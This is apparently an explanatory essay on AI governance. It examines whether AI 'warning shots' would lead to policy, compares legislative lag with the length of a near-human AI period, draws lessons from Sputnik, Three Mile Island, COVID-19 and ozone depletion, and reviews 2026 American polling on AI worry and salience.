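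Fear of catastrophe could also lead to policy. An incident could cause that fear, provided people blame the AI itself. If they blame terrorists or a foreign power, the obvious remedy is better AI for their own side. A persuasive demonstration could also frighten a few powerful people. A frightened president might push through restrictions that most of Washington disliked, though this would be harder if the rest of the government had already committed to an AI race.

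The last route is through national security. Officials might conclude that nobody can safely build superintelligence, including companies in their own country, and then seek a treaty or threaten to sabotage any project that continues. This reasoning is fragile because it depends on technical details. If a government doubts that it could find a rival's hidden data centre, or believes its own data centres are safe from attack, the same concern for national survival gives it a reason to go faster. Better verification methods would make all three routes easier, and this last one may not work without them.

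### Why the rules may hit the wrong developers

Policies meant to restrain AI development can backfire. Strict rules may be most likely in the places where the more careful developers work. If a careful company is six months ahead of a reckless one abroad, and a new law delays only the careful company by nine months, the reckless company ends up three months ahead. Some sceptics of warning shots think this kind of outcome is likely. They also say that if a government takes over AI development after a scare, the new leaders may be worse than the ones they replace.

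This argument depends on what the rule requires. If a law requires every developer in a country to run safety tests that a careful developer already runs, it delays careless developers while adding almost no work for the careful one. The danger is greatest when a rule delays every developer equally or applies only in a country that reckless developers can easily leave.

A deeper objection is that a frightening event might make everybody more afraid of AI without improving their understanding of it. Governing AI well requires getting many things right, such as which systems to cover, what to measure and who should check. Rules written in a panic could also last, because institutions and habits form around them. If machine-learning researchers find the rules foolish, they may turn against the whole idea of AI safety.

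One sceptic estimated the effect of a warning shot in 2023 in a world that would otherwise reach AGI in 2050 with a 1% chance of a good outcome, though he called his numbers very unreliable. He gave an 85% chance of no major effect, a 12% chance that the warning shot would make matters a lot worse, and a 3% chance that it would make them a lot better, which makes a major effect four times as likely to be harmful as helpful. The estimates reflect only one person's pessimism, but they show that someone can expect warning shots and still place little hope in them.

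COVID-19 is the sceptics' best example. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts already worried about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, argues that even a small chance that such work had caused the pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Few scientists do these experiments, and according to the supplement they have almost no benefit. Yet in August 2025 the experiments continued largely unrestricted around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding them. The issue had also become more partisan, so the pandemic may have made a ban less likely.

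Governments can respond forcefully to a crisis but aim at the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that some American officials already wanted to topple that government, and the attacks gave them an opening. It argues that politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI accident in the same way. But officials who wanted a crash programme to build superintelligence could use the same accident.

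Engineers have to be prepared as well. When fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to identify the probable cause and redesign the cabin. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts this with AI companies, which cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to a particular part and usually retrain the model until it misbehaves less. A regulator who demanded an accident report might therefore learn what the model did but not why. Developers have to understand their models to comply with a rule requiring proof that a fault has been removed, but not to obey an order to stop training.

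### What preparation could change

People who want to prepare for warning shots argue that the sceptics' uncertainty is a reason to do so, because preparation can matter a lot when the reaction could go either way, and adds little when a good or bad reaction is certain. If preparation doubled the odds of a good reaction, for example, it would raise a 50% chance to 67%, but a 2% chance to only about 4%. One sceptic gives a major effect a 20% chance of being good, which the same doubling would raise to 33%. But he also thinks a major effect is only 15% likely, so preparation would raise the overall chance of a good major effect by about two percentage points. Someone who agrees with him about how rarely warning shots matter could reasonably work on something else.

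Another argument for preparation is that governments usually find it much easier to justify responding to something that has already happened than making rules against an abstract future danger. After a warning shot, advocates could ask for that kind of response. Preparation could include agreeing on thresholds and responses in advance, as in Grace's account of how people design fire alarms.

Planning for a warning shot has its own dangers. People who do it may start to hope for one, or exaggerate an ambiguous result because they believe the underlying risk is high. If the public notices the exaggeration, it will trust the next warning less. Waiting for a suitable accident can also become an excuse for not arguing the case now.

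### Whether a law could arrive before superintelligence

A good law can still come too late. If a government starts only when the near-human period starts, a measure helps on this condition:

recognition time + lawmaking time + time to take effect < length of the near-human period

The left-hand side is the response lag. Work done before the period begins reduces it month for month.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force 40 months later, in August 2024. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began 24 months after that, in August 2026. The 64 months from proposal to enforcement don't include the time officials needed to recognise the problem.

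| Length of near-human period | Result if the Commission proposes the law on the first day | Latest proposal date for enforcement by the last day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Negotiations are still going on when the period ends | 58 months before the period starts |
| 2 years | Negotiations are still going on when the period ends | 40 months before the period starts |
| 10 years | Enforcement starts with 56 months left | 56 months after the period starts |

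If the period lasted two years, enforcement of a law that came into force on the first day would begin only on the last day. If it lasted six months, enforcement would begin a year and a half after the period ended. Only a ten-year period leaves enough time for ordinary legislation, and even then, legislation prompted by an accident in the sixth year would come too late.

The 64-month figure arguably overstates the lag for general-purpose models, because lawmakers added the rules for them during the negotiations. Measuring from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 might be fairer, and gives 45 months. The duties applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, so the lag would be 33 months for a company that complied straight away. Both figures are still longer than two years. Legislatures can also act faster. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks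 of the September 2001 attacks, partly because officials already had proposals ready, as Kingdon's theory would suggest. The EU's lag is therefore evidence about normal lawmaking and does not set a minimum.

The length of the period matters more than any of these adjustments. The sceptic who put numbers on warning shots expected more than three months but less than five years to pass between the first AGI and another developer destroying the world with one. A policy process as long as the EU's would not finish even within five years. But he also thought the chance of survival might rise from 10% to 55% if the world somehow had 15 years to work with AGI before anybody could do such damage, and knew it. So even someone very pessimistic about public reactions can value a long near-human period very highly, if people know how long it will be.

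AI also keeps improving while lawmakers work. If time horizons double every four months, a rate that researchers dispute, they grow eightfold in a year. A system that starts with a four-hour horizon would reach 32 hours after one year and 256 hours, or more than six working weeks, after two. Over the EU's 64 months, 16 doublings would bring it to about 262,000 hours, or some 130 years of full-time work. That last figure is not a forecast, but it shows that either the trend breaks or the law arrives in a world very different from the one it was drafted for.

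The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If horizons double every eight months, they grow by a factor of only 2.8 in a year, and the same four-hour horizon takes 64 months to reach about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. That would still be a large change, but lawmakers could plan for it. They could, for instance, tie duties to the results of regular tests, so that the law covers new abilities without a new vote. A rule that lists the dangerous abilities AI has when lawmakers write it would become outdated much sooner.

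Some instruments avoid most of this delay. A government can use existing powers, such as executive orders, export controls on advanced chips or conditions on its own purchases. Before the near-human period, a legislature can pass a law that takes effect only when an AI system crosses a stated threshold. A company can stop its own training run in a day. If officials needed a month each to recognise a danger, write an order and put it into effect, half of a six-month near-human period would remain. At a four-month doubling time, horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in those three months.

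Each of these fast instruments has a weakness. The next president can revoke an executive order as quickly as the last one signed it, and a company that pauses alone has a strong reason to start again when a competitor catches up. A law with a threshold is more durable, but legislators have to guess years ahead which measurement will matter. These instruments also shorten only the later parts of the lag. Somebody in government still has to learn that a dangerous system exists, and when developers keep their best models inside the company for months, that may take longer than writing the order. A law requiring developers to tell officials about unreleased models would therefore speed up every other fast instrument, if legislators passed it before it was needed.

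## Past technologies and hazards as evidence

Governments sometimes move much faster than the EU did with its AI Act. The United States created a space agency within a year of the first Soviet satellite, and in early 2020 many rich countries closed schools and shops within about three months of the first reports of COVID-19. In both cases, as with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the thinning of the ozone layer, some experts had warnings before most people cared. The four cases differ in what the public could eventually see, how quickly policy followed, and whether that policy addressed the danger.

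### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Americans already had reasons to take Soviet technology seriously. According to NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*, most knew that the Soviets had built an atomic bomb sooner than US authorities expected and had kept pace on the hydrogen bomb. In August 1957 the Soviet government had also claimed a successful test of an intercontinental missile. None of this had made a deep impression on Americans. The Soviets had also announced their plan to build a satellite long before the launch, and four days beforehand a Soviet scientist told a conference in Washington that it was imminent.

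Alarm still took several days to build. On the night of the launch, most people who called New York's planetarium wanted help tracking the satellite, and the city's police headquarters received no calls about it. A *Newsweek* correspondent reported "massive indifference" in Boston. According to NASA, the furor was almost universal within a week. In *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, Launius calls the mood hysteria and compares the effect on public opinion to that of Pearl Harbor.

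Polls from the time show much less alarm. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them a year later at a seminar recorded in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). In one national polling firm's sample, 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was still at least level. Gallup found that only half of its sample in Washington and Chicago saw Sputnik as a blow to American prestige. Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it was in Washington. Politicians took their cue from the newspapers, and both assumed the public was more worried than it was.

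These polls show what ordinary people thought better than newspaper columns do, though some covered only one city or state. The timing may explain part of the disagreement. According to Space.com's *Sputnik Moments*, Launius later said that concern did not peak until two months after the launch. By then the Soviets had put a dog in orbit, and the first American attempt to launch a satellite had ended in flames. Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* attributes much of the crisis to the media but finds real fear among some prominent people. When the US budget director said everybody would forget the satellite within six months, a former American envoy to Luxembourg replied that they might all be dead by then.

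If Michael was right, a warning shot can change policy without making an issue especially salient to voters, as long as politicians believe voters care. It can also attract attention without improving public understanding. In a Baltimore survey before the launch, 60% of people had heard of earth satellites, but only about 17% had a realistic idea of what they were. Neither figure changed much afterwards, despite enormous press coverage.

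The law changed faster than public knowledge did. Senate hearings opened in November 1957, and in February 1958 President Eisenhower asked his scientific advisers to plan a space agency. He signed the law creating NASA on 29 July, and the agency started work on 1 October, 362 days after Sputnik's launch. As Launius explains, the government could expand an aeronautics agency that had existed since 1915 instead of starting from nothing.

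The education law that followed Sputnik had an even longer history. The Senate had passed bills for federal education funding in three Congresses, but all of them had failed in the House of Representatives, according to a Senate account that STS Infrastructures quotes. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible, suggested presenting the next bill as a defence measure. The Senate Historical Office's *Stewart E. McClure* traces the National Defense Education Act to his memo. The Act became law on 2 September 1958, eleven months after the launch, and allowed for 5,500 fellowships over four years, according to the text in Teaching Legal History's *National Defense Education Act of 1958*. McClure fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur because he attached an old proposal to a new problem while the policy window was open.

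These laws addressed the fear of falling behind in science, but many Americans were more worried about missiles, because a rocket that could lift a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. In late 1957 the CIA projected that the Soviets would have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and Air Force intelligence projected 500. According to Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960. The United States never had fewer of these missiles than the Soviet Union during the supposed "missile gap".

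Much of the mistake came from confusing what the Soviets could build with what they were likely to build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged it by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The Air Force stood to gain from high estimates, and the Democrats used them against a Republican president. American officials could make the same mistake about a rival's progress in AI, especially if the rival keeps its best systems secret and wants to look strong.

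Eisenhower's government knew a good deal about Soviet rockets but had told the public little, and critics argued afterwards that more openness would have reduced the shock of Sputnik. According to NASA's history, this is doubtful, because Americans had paid so little attention to the evidence they already had. Similarly, publishing test results for unreleased AI models would help officials and journalists who were already looking for such evidence, but most voters might not notice until something happened.

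Sputnik's launch in 1957 is strong evidence that one visible event can bring policy forward, but the policy it prompted was to speed up American technology development. A treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit came only in 1967. The US sped up partly because Sputnik was a rival's success, and the obvious response to falling behind is to catch up. American companies built many of the AI systems that came closest to human level by 2026, so the US government has less reason to react to them in the same way. If a Chinese system suddenly took the lead, the comparison with Sputnik would be much closer.

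### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and most later studies found no detectable effect on the health of people nearby. Two days after the accident began, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and around 140,000 people left the area.

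Public concern rose within days of the Three Mile Island accident. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier, so many people could already picture what might be going wrong. Familiarity with the danger seems to have strengthened the reaction here, although a warning shot usually has to be somewhat surprising to have an effect.

Engineers had received a warning 18 months earlier, but it drew much less attention and changed very little, even among people whose job was to learn from it. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and its core was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both plants, urged the company to send operators clearer instructions,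 but it had not done so by the time of the Pennsylvania accident.

The accident itself led to many changes. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. In October 1979 it reported serious failures in training, procedures and attitudes, both in the industry and at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. The agency didn't license another reactor to run at full power until August 1980. It demanded better training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding area. The industry set up an institute to inspect plants and share lessons from incidents such as the one in Ohio.

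These measures fitted the danger well because investigators could reconstruct what had gone wrong minute by minute. They also came quickly because the regulator already existed and could withhold licences. A government facing its first serious AI accident without such a regulator would have to create one or stretch its existing powers. It might also find, as critics of the AI companies warn, that nobody could explain why the system behaved as it did.

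Support for building more reactors fell in opinion polls after the Three Mile Island accident and then partly recovered. By the early 1980s, opponents usually outnumbered supporters. These polls alone do not establish that the accident turned the public against nuclear power or ended reactor construction in the United States.

Orders for new American reactors had almost stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities ordered around 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. Electricity demand was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, interest rates had risen, and reactors were costing far more than utilities had planned. The utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident therefore cannot have caused the collapse in orders, though the stricter rules and public opposition that followed probably made a recovery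 harder. Utilities still finished many of the plants they had already started, and the number of operating reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

Nuclear companies were already losing customers when they faced regulation, whereas AI companies in 2026 are selling a product that more firms want each year. An accident of the same severity would therefore probably slow AI less than the dates of the nuclear case alone suggest. It could still lead to safety rules as good as those of 1980, because those rules did not depend on the industry shrinking.

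### COVID-19

A slow AI takeoff is supposed to let people learn from problems with weaker systems, act on early signs of danger, and agree in time that the problem is serious. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that most of the world's institutions had the same opportunities with COVID-19 and wasted them.

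Governments learned some useful lessons from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but failed to adapt them to COVID-19, which also spread through people who had no symptoms. Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, yet most governments did not stockpile medical supplies. After the epidemic started in China, Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing, but most did not use that time. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu.

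Krakovna also notes that people took a long time to agree that the virus was a serious problem. Anybody who acted in time had to do so before most people agreed, and so risked looking hysterical, while people who dismissed the danger looked prudent. She expects the same with AI, because sceptics can keep deciding that each new system is not real AI. She wrote that it is not clear that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve before general AI arrives.

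Other AI safety researchers have objected that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus was irrelevant to most people until it was suddenly everywhere. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but would be very quick for a technology that takes years to become dangerous.

A delay matters more when the problem grows faster. If infections double every three days, as they did in some Western cities before the lockdowns, they double about 20 times in two months. If AI time horizons double every four months, two months is half a doubling. That comparison makes the objection look very strong, but governments acted within two months partly because hospitals were filling up, and AI might never produce a crisis as clear. If governments responded at the pace of the EU's AI Act, time horizons would double 16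 times first, which is not far from the 20 doublings for infections.

Governments responded to Covid-19 much better than they prepared for it. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief package worth about $2.2 trillion, a sum that almost nobody would have proposed in January. In December British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines to pass large trials, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Enormous amounts of money and scientific effort went into the response once the danger was undeniable. A similar response to AI would be useful only if the danger became undeniable while people could still control the systems.

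Governments also learned something from successive waves of COVID-19. In a later comment on her post, Krakovna said that they generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that smaller AI disasters could teach them to respond. But Britain had delayed its lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant to avoid "cancelling Christmas". When Omicron came, Britain and Canada imposed travel bans after the variant was already spreading at home, even though officials knew by then that late measures worked badly.

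The record on preventing the next pandemic is more discouraging. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) amended the rules that govern international health emergencies, and the changes took effect in September 2025. In May 2025 they adopted a pandemic agreement but postponed its hardest part, an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. The United States took no part in the agreement. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. The country left the WHO in January 2026.

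In 2026, AI governance researchers estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic had caused 15 to 35 million excess deaths. They thought societies had done surprisingly little since then to prevent another pandemic, even though they could stockpile protective equipment, test wastewater for new diseases and clean the air in buildings. These measures are cheap compared with another pandemic, and hardly anybody has a commercial reason to oppose them. Restraining AI would cost companies and their customers far more. If tens of millions of deaths did not lead to adequate prevention where it was easier, a smaller AI accident is unlikely to lead to it without much preparation.

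### The ozone layer

The protection of the ozone layer is the most encouraging of the four cases, and the slowest. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. They argued that the chlorine would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Scientists had not yet observed any ozone loss they could attribute to CFCs.

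Many American consumers nevertheless stopped buying CFC spray cans within a couple of years, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. The public and the government thus acted on a warning based largely on theory, without a disaster. It helped that the predicted harm, more skin cancer, was easy to understand, and that people could protect themselves and others by buying a different deodorant. International action then stalled, as other uses of CFCs grew and several governments and chemical companies resisted further limits.

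In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by around 40% since the 1970s. Satellite images then showed that the loss covered a vast area, and the phrase "ozone hole" gave people a simple way to imagine it. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists firmly established that chlorine from CFCs had caused the hole only around the time of the signing and in the months after it.

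The Montreal Protocol was possible partly because few companies made CFCs. Five firms produced all the CFCs in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments could track the output of a few factories far more easily than they could monitor millions of refrigerators. They also had few companies to persuade, and the largest could afford to develop alternatives.

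Substitutes made those companies easier to win over. Pumps and other gases could already replace CFCs in most spray cans. Refrigeration was harder, but DuPont said in 1986 that it could develop replacements in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A ban covering every producer could even help a company that was ahead on replacements, because customers would have to buy them and competitors could not undercut the company with CFCs. DuPont came out in favour of international limits that year.

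The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so a country gained less by refusing to join. The version signed in 1987 would not have been enough by itself, but members could tighten the limits as evidence and substitutes improved. Within five years they had replaced the 50% cut with a plan to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996. Scientists now expect ozone over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level around 2066.

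Like CFCs, the most advanced AI models are made by a few companies. Those companies depend on chips that even fewer companies can make, so governments would have a small number of places to inspect. But refrigerator owners would accept any replacement for CFCs that kept their food cold, while general AI has no comparable substitute. Some researchers suggest building specialised AI systems instead. These might be adequate for drug discovery or weather forecasting, but not for a company that wants one system able to do any job. Many officials also expect AI to have great military value, which no general expected of CFCs.

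The timetable is also much too slow to fit within most near-human periods. Thirteen years passed between the hypothesis and the treaty. Governments signed the treaty only 28 months after the discovery of the hole, but that speed depended on a decade of earlier research and an international framework convention they had signed two months before the discovery was published.

### How far the comparison goes

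| Case | What became visible | Time until the public cared | Policy and timing | Did it meet the danger? | Main difference from near-human AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | A Soviet satellite in orbit | Days to two months, with limited alarm in polls | A space agency and an education law within a year | Partly. It built up science, while the feared missile gap did not exist | A rival's success made catching up the obvious response |
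| Three Mile Island | A partial meltdown and an evacuation | Days | An inquiry in seven months and major safety rules in under two years | Largely, for reactor safety | A regulator already existed, and demand for reactors was falling |
| COVID-19 | Full hospitals and rising deaths | About two to three months | Lockdowns within about three months and vaccines within a year | Late for that pandemic, and weak on the next one | The harm was familiar, and nobody was selling the virus |
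| Ozone depletion | A hole over Antarctica, 11 years after the hypothesis | A year or two in the United States, then again after 1985 | A US ban on most CFC spray cans in four years and a treaty in 13 | Yes, after governments tightened the treaty | Substitutes existed or were in prospect, and CFCs had little military value |

Visible events look very powerful in the table partly because people remember the events that changed something. Hardly anybody outside the industry remembers the stuck valve in Ohio. Suppose 40 alarming events occurred and four of them led to major policies. A historian who knew only those four would conclude that alarming events always lead to major policies, when the true rate was 10%. This selective memory can also make people too pessimistic, because a disaster prevented early leaves little to remember. That may contribute to sleepwalk bias.

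Four cases would be too few even without this problem. If only half of all alarming events led to major policies, four events chosen at random would all have done so about 6% of the time. The cases also come from a few rich countries, mostly the United States, within about 60 years. They can show that a fast response or a successful treaty is possible, but give almost no information about how likely either would be for AI.

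The cases are also weak evidence about acclimation. Three of them center on a sudden event, and the ozone hole was new to the public even though it had been growing for years. A fairer comparison for a smooth near-human period would be a technology that became more dangerous in small steps while millions of people found it more useful. Cars and social media are closer to this, and regulation of both came long after people had started to depend on them.

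Unlike all four hazards, AI can speed up its own development. The coronavirus came closest, since new variants spread more easily than the original, but it could not deliberately make itself evolve faster. Policymakers in these cases could usually assume that the danger would be roughly the same when their measures took effect as when they studied it. If AI systems do more and more of the work to build their successors, that assumption will become less reliable throughout the near-human period.

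AI can also take part in the response. Officials could use it to draft a law in a day or to search thousands of incident reports for an early warning such as the one from Ohio. Historical lags would then overestimate how long a response takes. But companies could use the same systems to lobby against the law and persuade voters that it was unnecessary. Officials might also have to rely on an AI system's own account of whether AI was safe, which regulators of CFCs and reactors never had to do.

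## What opinion surveys show as AI has improved

Most Americans say they are worried about AI. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

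In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, with a margin of error of two points for the whole sample. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of respondents saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

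The 73% and the 33% come from different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about something that could happen, while ABC and its partners asked how large the risk was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might be very concerned, as she would be about boarding a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and still not call the risk high. Quinnipiac's share of very concerned respondents, 38%, is close to the 33% who saw a high risk in the ABC poll. So probably about a third of American adults treat extinction from AI as a serious prospect, and roughly another third feel uneasy when a pollster raises it.

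Support for regulation is higher still, though the questions make it easy to say yes. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Slower development is meant as a drawback, but people who already think AI is moving too fast would see it as a benefit. A harder question would have been whether to require the standards even if that meant giving up cheaper medicine or a lead over China. When given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents chose stopping development of powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.

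### Whether worry has grown

Evidence of a change in opinion has to come from pollsters who repeated a question, because two polls with different wording cannot show a trend. Gallup regularly asks American workers whether technology could make their jobs obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worried about this in 2026, up seven points in a year. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Reuters and Ipsos have asked voters whether AI could endanger humankind.

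Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, repeated several questions between December 2025 and October 2026. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) covers its September poll. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* and *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (both Navigator Research, 2026) cover the October poll.

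| Repeated question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% in December 2022 | 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI could endanger humankind (voters) | About the same in August 2025 | 62% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Little different in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
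| Saad: technology could make my job obsolete (workers) | 20% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| Navigator Research: want more regulation of AI | 60% in December 2025 | 66% in October 2026 |
| Navigator Research: unfavourable view of AI | 41% in December 2025 | 51% in September 2026 and 45% in October |
| Boudreau: oppose a data centre in my community | 32% in December 2025 | 58% in September 2026 |

Broad fears about AI's effects on humanity and daily life barely changed in 2026, while people's fears for their own jobs or towns rose. The broad fears may have had less room to grow, because someone who told Reuters/Ipsos in 2025 that AI could endanger humankind would give the same answer in 2026 even if they had become much more frightened. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll of 18–21 September, is an exception to the pattern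 because it describes a fast rise in worry about AI generally.

The rise in fear for jobs is probably real, though it may be smaller than seven points. For illustration, if Gallup had interviewed 500 workers each year, sampling error alone could move the difference by about five points either way. The change in opinion about data centres is far too large for sampling error to explain. Strong opposition to a local data centre also rose, from 17% to 36%.

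Pew's figures fit the argument about acclimation best. Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, when many people first tried ChatGPT, then stayed level for two years while the systems improved greatly. A sudden, shared surprise may have alarmed people in a way that the steady improvement afterwards did not. But people may also have formed a reasonable opinion in 2023 and seen no reason to change their answer, since "more concerned than excited" does not record how concerned they are.

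Opinion can also recover quickly. In Navigator's polling, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September. By early October, the figures were 46% and 45%. The share who wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI kept rising over the same weeks, so people can want politicians to spend more time on AI without liking it any less. Some may want politicians to help the industry, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, since two-thirds want more regulation and only 12% want less.

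### Why AI can drive a quarter of votes or 1% of them

Gallup measures salience rather than concern by asking an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People can give more than one answer. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone between 1 and 19 July, and fewer than 0.5% gave an answer about the advancement of computers or technology, the category that most naturally includes AI.

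The figure then rose to 1% in August and stayed there in September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In a sample the size of July's, 1% is 12 people, so the increase could easily be chance. Gallup had recorded no more than 1% in any month since November 2025. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

Gallup's categories could hide some worry about AI, because a person who fears that AI will take her job may answer "unemployment". But in September only 1% gave an answer about unemployment or jobs. Even if all of them had AI in mind, the total for AI would be about 2%.

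The open question can detect both sudden dangers and problems that build up over time. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans named terrorism a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and fewer than 1% did by August 2026. Gallup found that the share naming economic problems rose from 16% in December 2006 to 86% in February 2009, as a slowdown became a financial crisis. So the low figure for technology means that few people put AI first, despite the abilities AI systems had gained by September 2026.

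Other ways of asking give much higher figures. Navigator Research asks people which five issues from a list the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in the poll of 1–5 October. No other issue's share rose as much during the year. By October AI was level with crime and taxes, but still far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61% chose.

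Surveys around the midterm elections in November produced both the highest and the lowest figures. In the midterm Voter Poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote, and 33% called them a major factor. The Republican polling firm Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes. According to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said at a Newsweek event that AI came last, at 1%. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

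| How the pollster asked | Poll | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how much AI and data centres mattered to your vote | Midterm Voter Poll, November 2026 | 23% crucial and 33% a major factor |
| Choose five priorities for the president and Congress from a list | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 21% |
| Say what drove your vote | Cygnal, after the midterms, reported by Mills | 1% |
| Name the country's most important problem, without a list | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% for technology |

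One voter could contribute to all of these results without contradicting herself. Suppose a warehouse worker thinks AI could endanger humanity and expects it to take her job within ten years. If a pollster asks only about AI, she calls it a major factor in her vote, but she would say the same about prices, healthcare and the war with Iran. Asked to choose from a list, she picks those three issues, immigration and AI. When asked what decided her vote, she says prices, and when asked to name the country's biggest problem, she says its government. She therefore counts as an AI voter in the first two rows of the table but not in the last two.

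Climate change shows the same effect within Gallup's polling. In October, Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters how important each of 11 issues would be to their vote. Climate change came last, but 29% called it extremely important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. A month earlier, only 1% of adults had named climate change, pollution or the environment as the country's most important problem. When people rate issues separately, they can call several extremely important. Half of the voters gave that rating to the economy, half to healthcare and 47% to the war, which are the top three issues in Saad (2026), *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

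People also choose an issue more often when a survey lists it, because the list reminds them of worries they would not have brought up themselves. When Pew asked voters what they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, 29% spontaneously mentioned economic issues, and no other category passed 9%, according to Diena.lt's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a Lithuanian article about the campaign. In a September Emerson poll that asked about specific issues, the regulation of AI was among the leading influences on votes, according to the same article. If people picked five topics from a list of 20, the average topic would get 25%, so 21% for AI would be slightly below average.

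These differences also explain why AI's salience can triple in one poll and hardly move in another. Suppose AI rises from eighth to fifth on the priority lists of 20% of people. Navigator's figure would rise by 20 points, and Gallup's would not change. In 2026 AI seems to have moved from the bottom to the middle of many people's lists, but very few people ranked it first.

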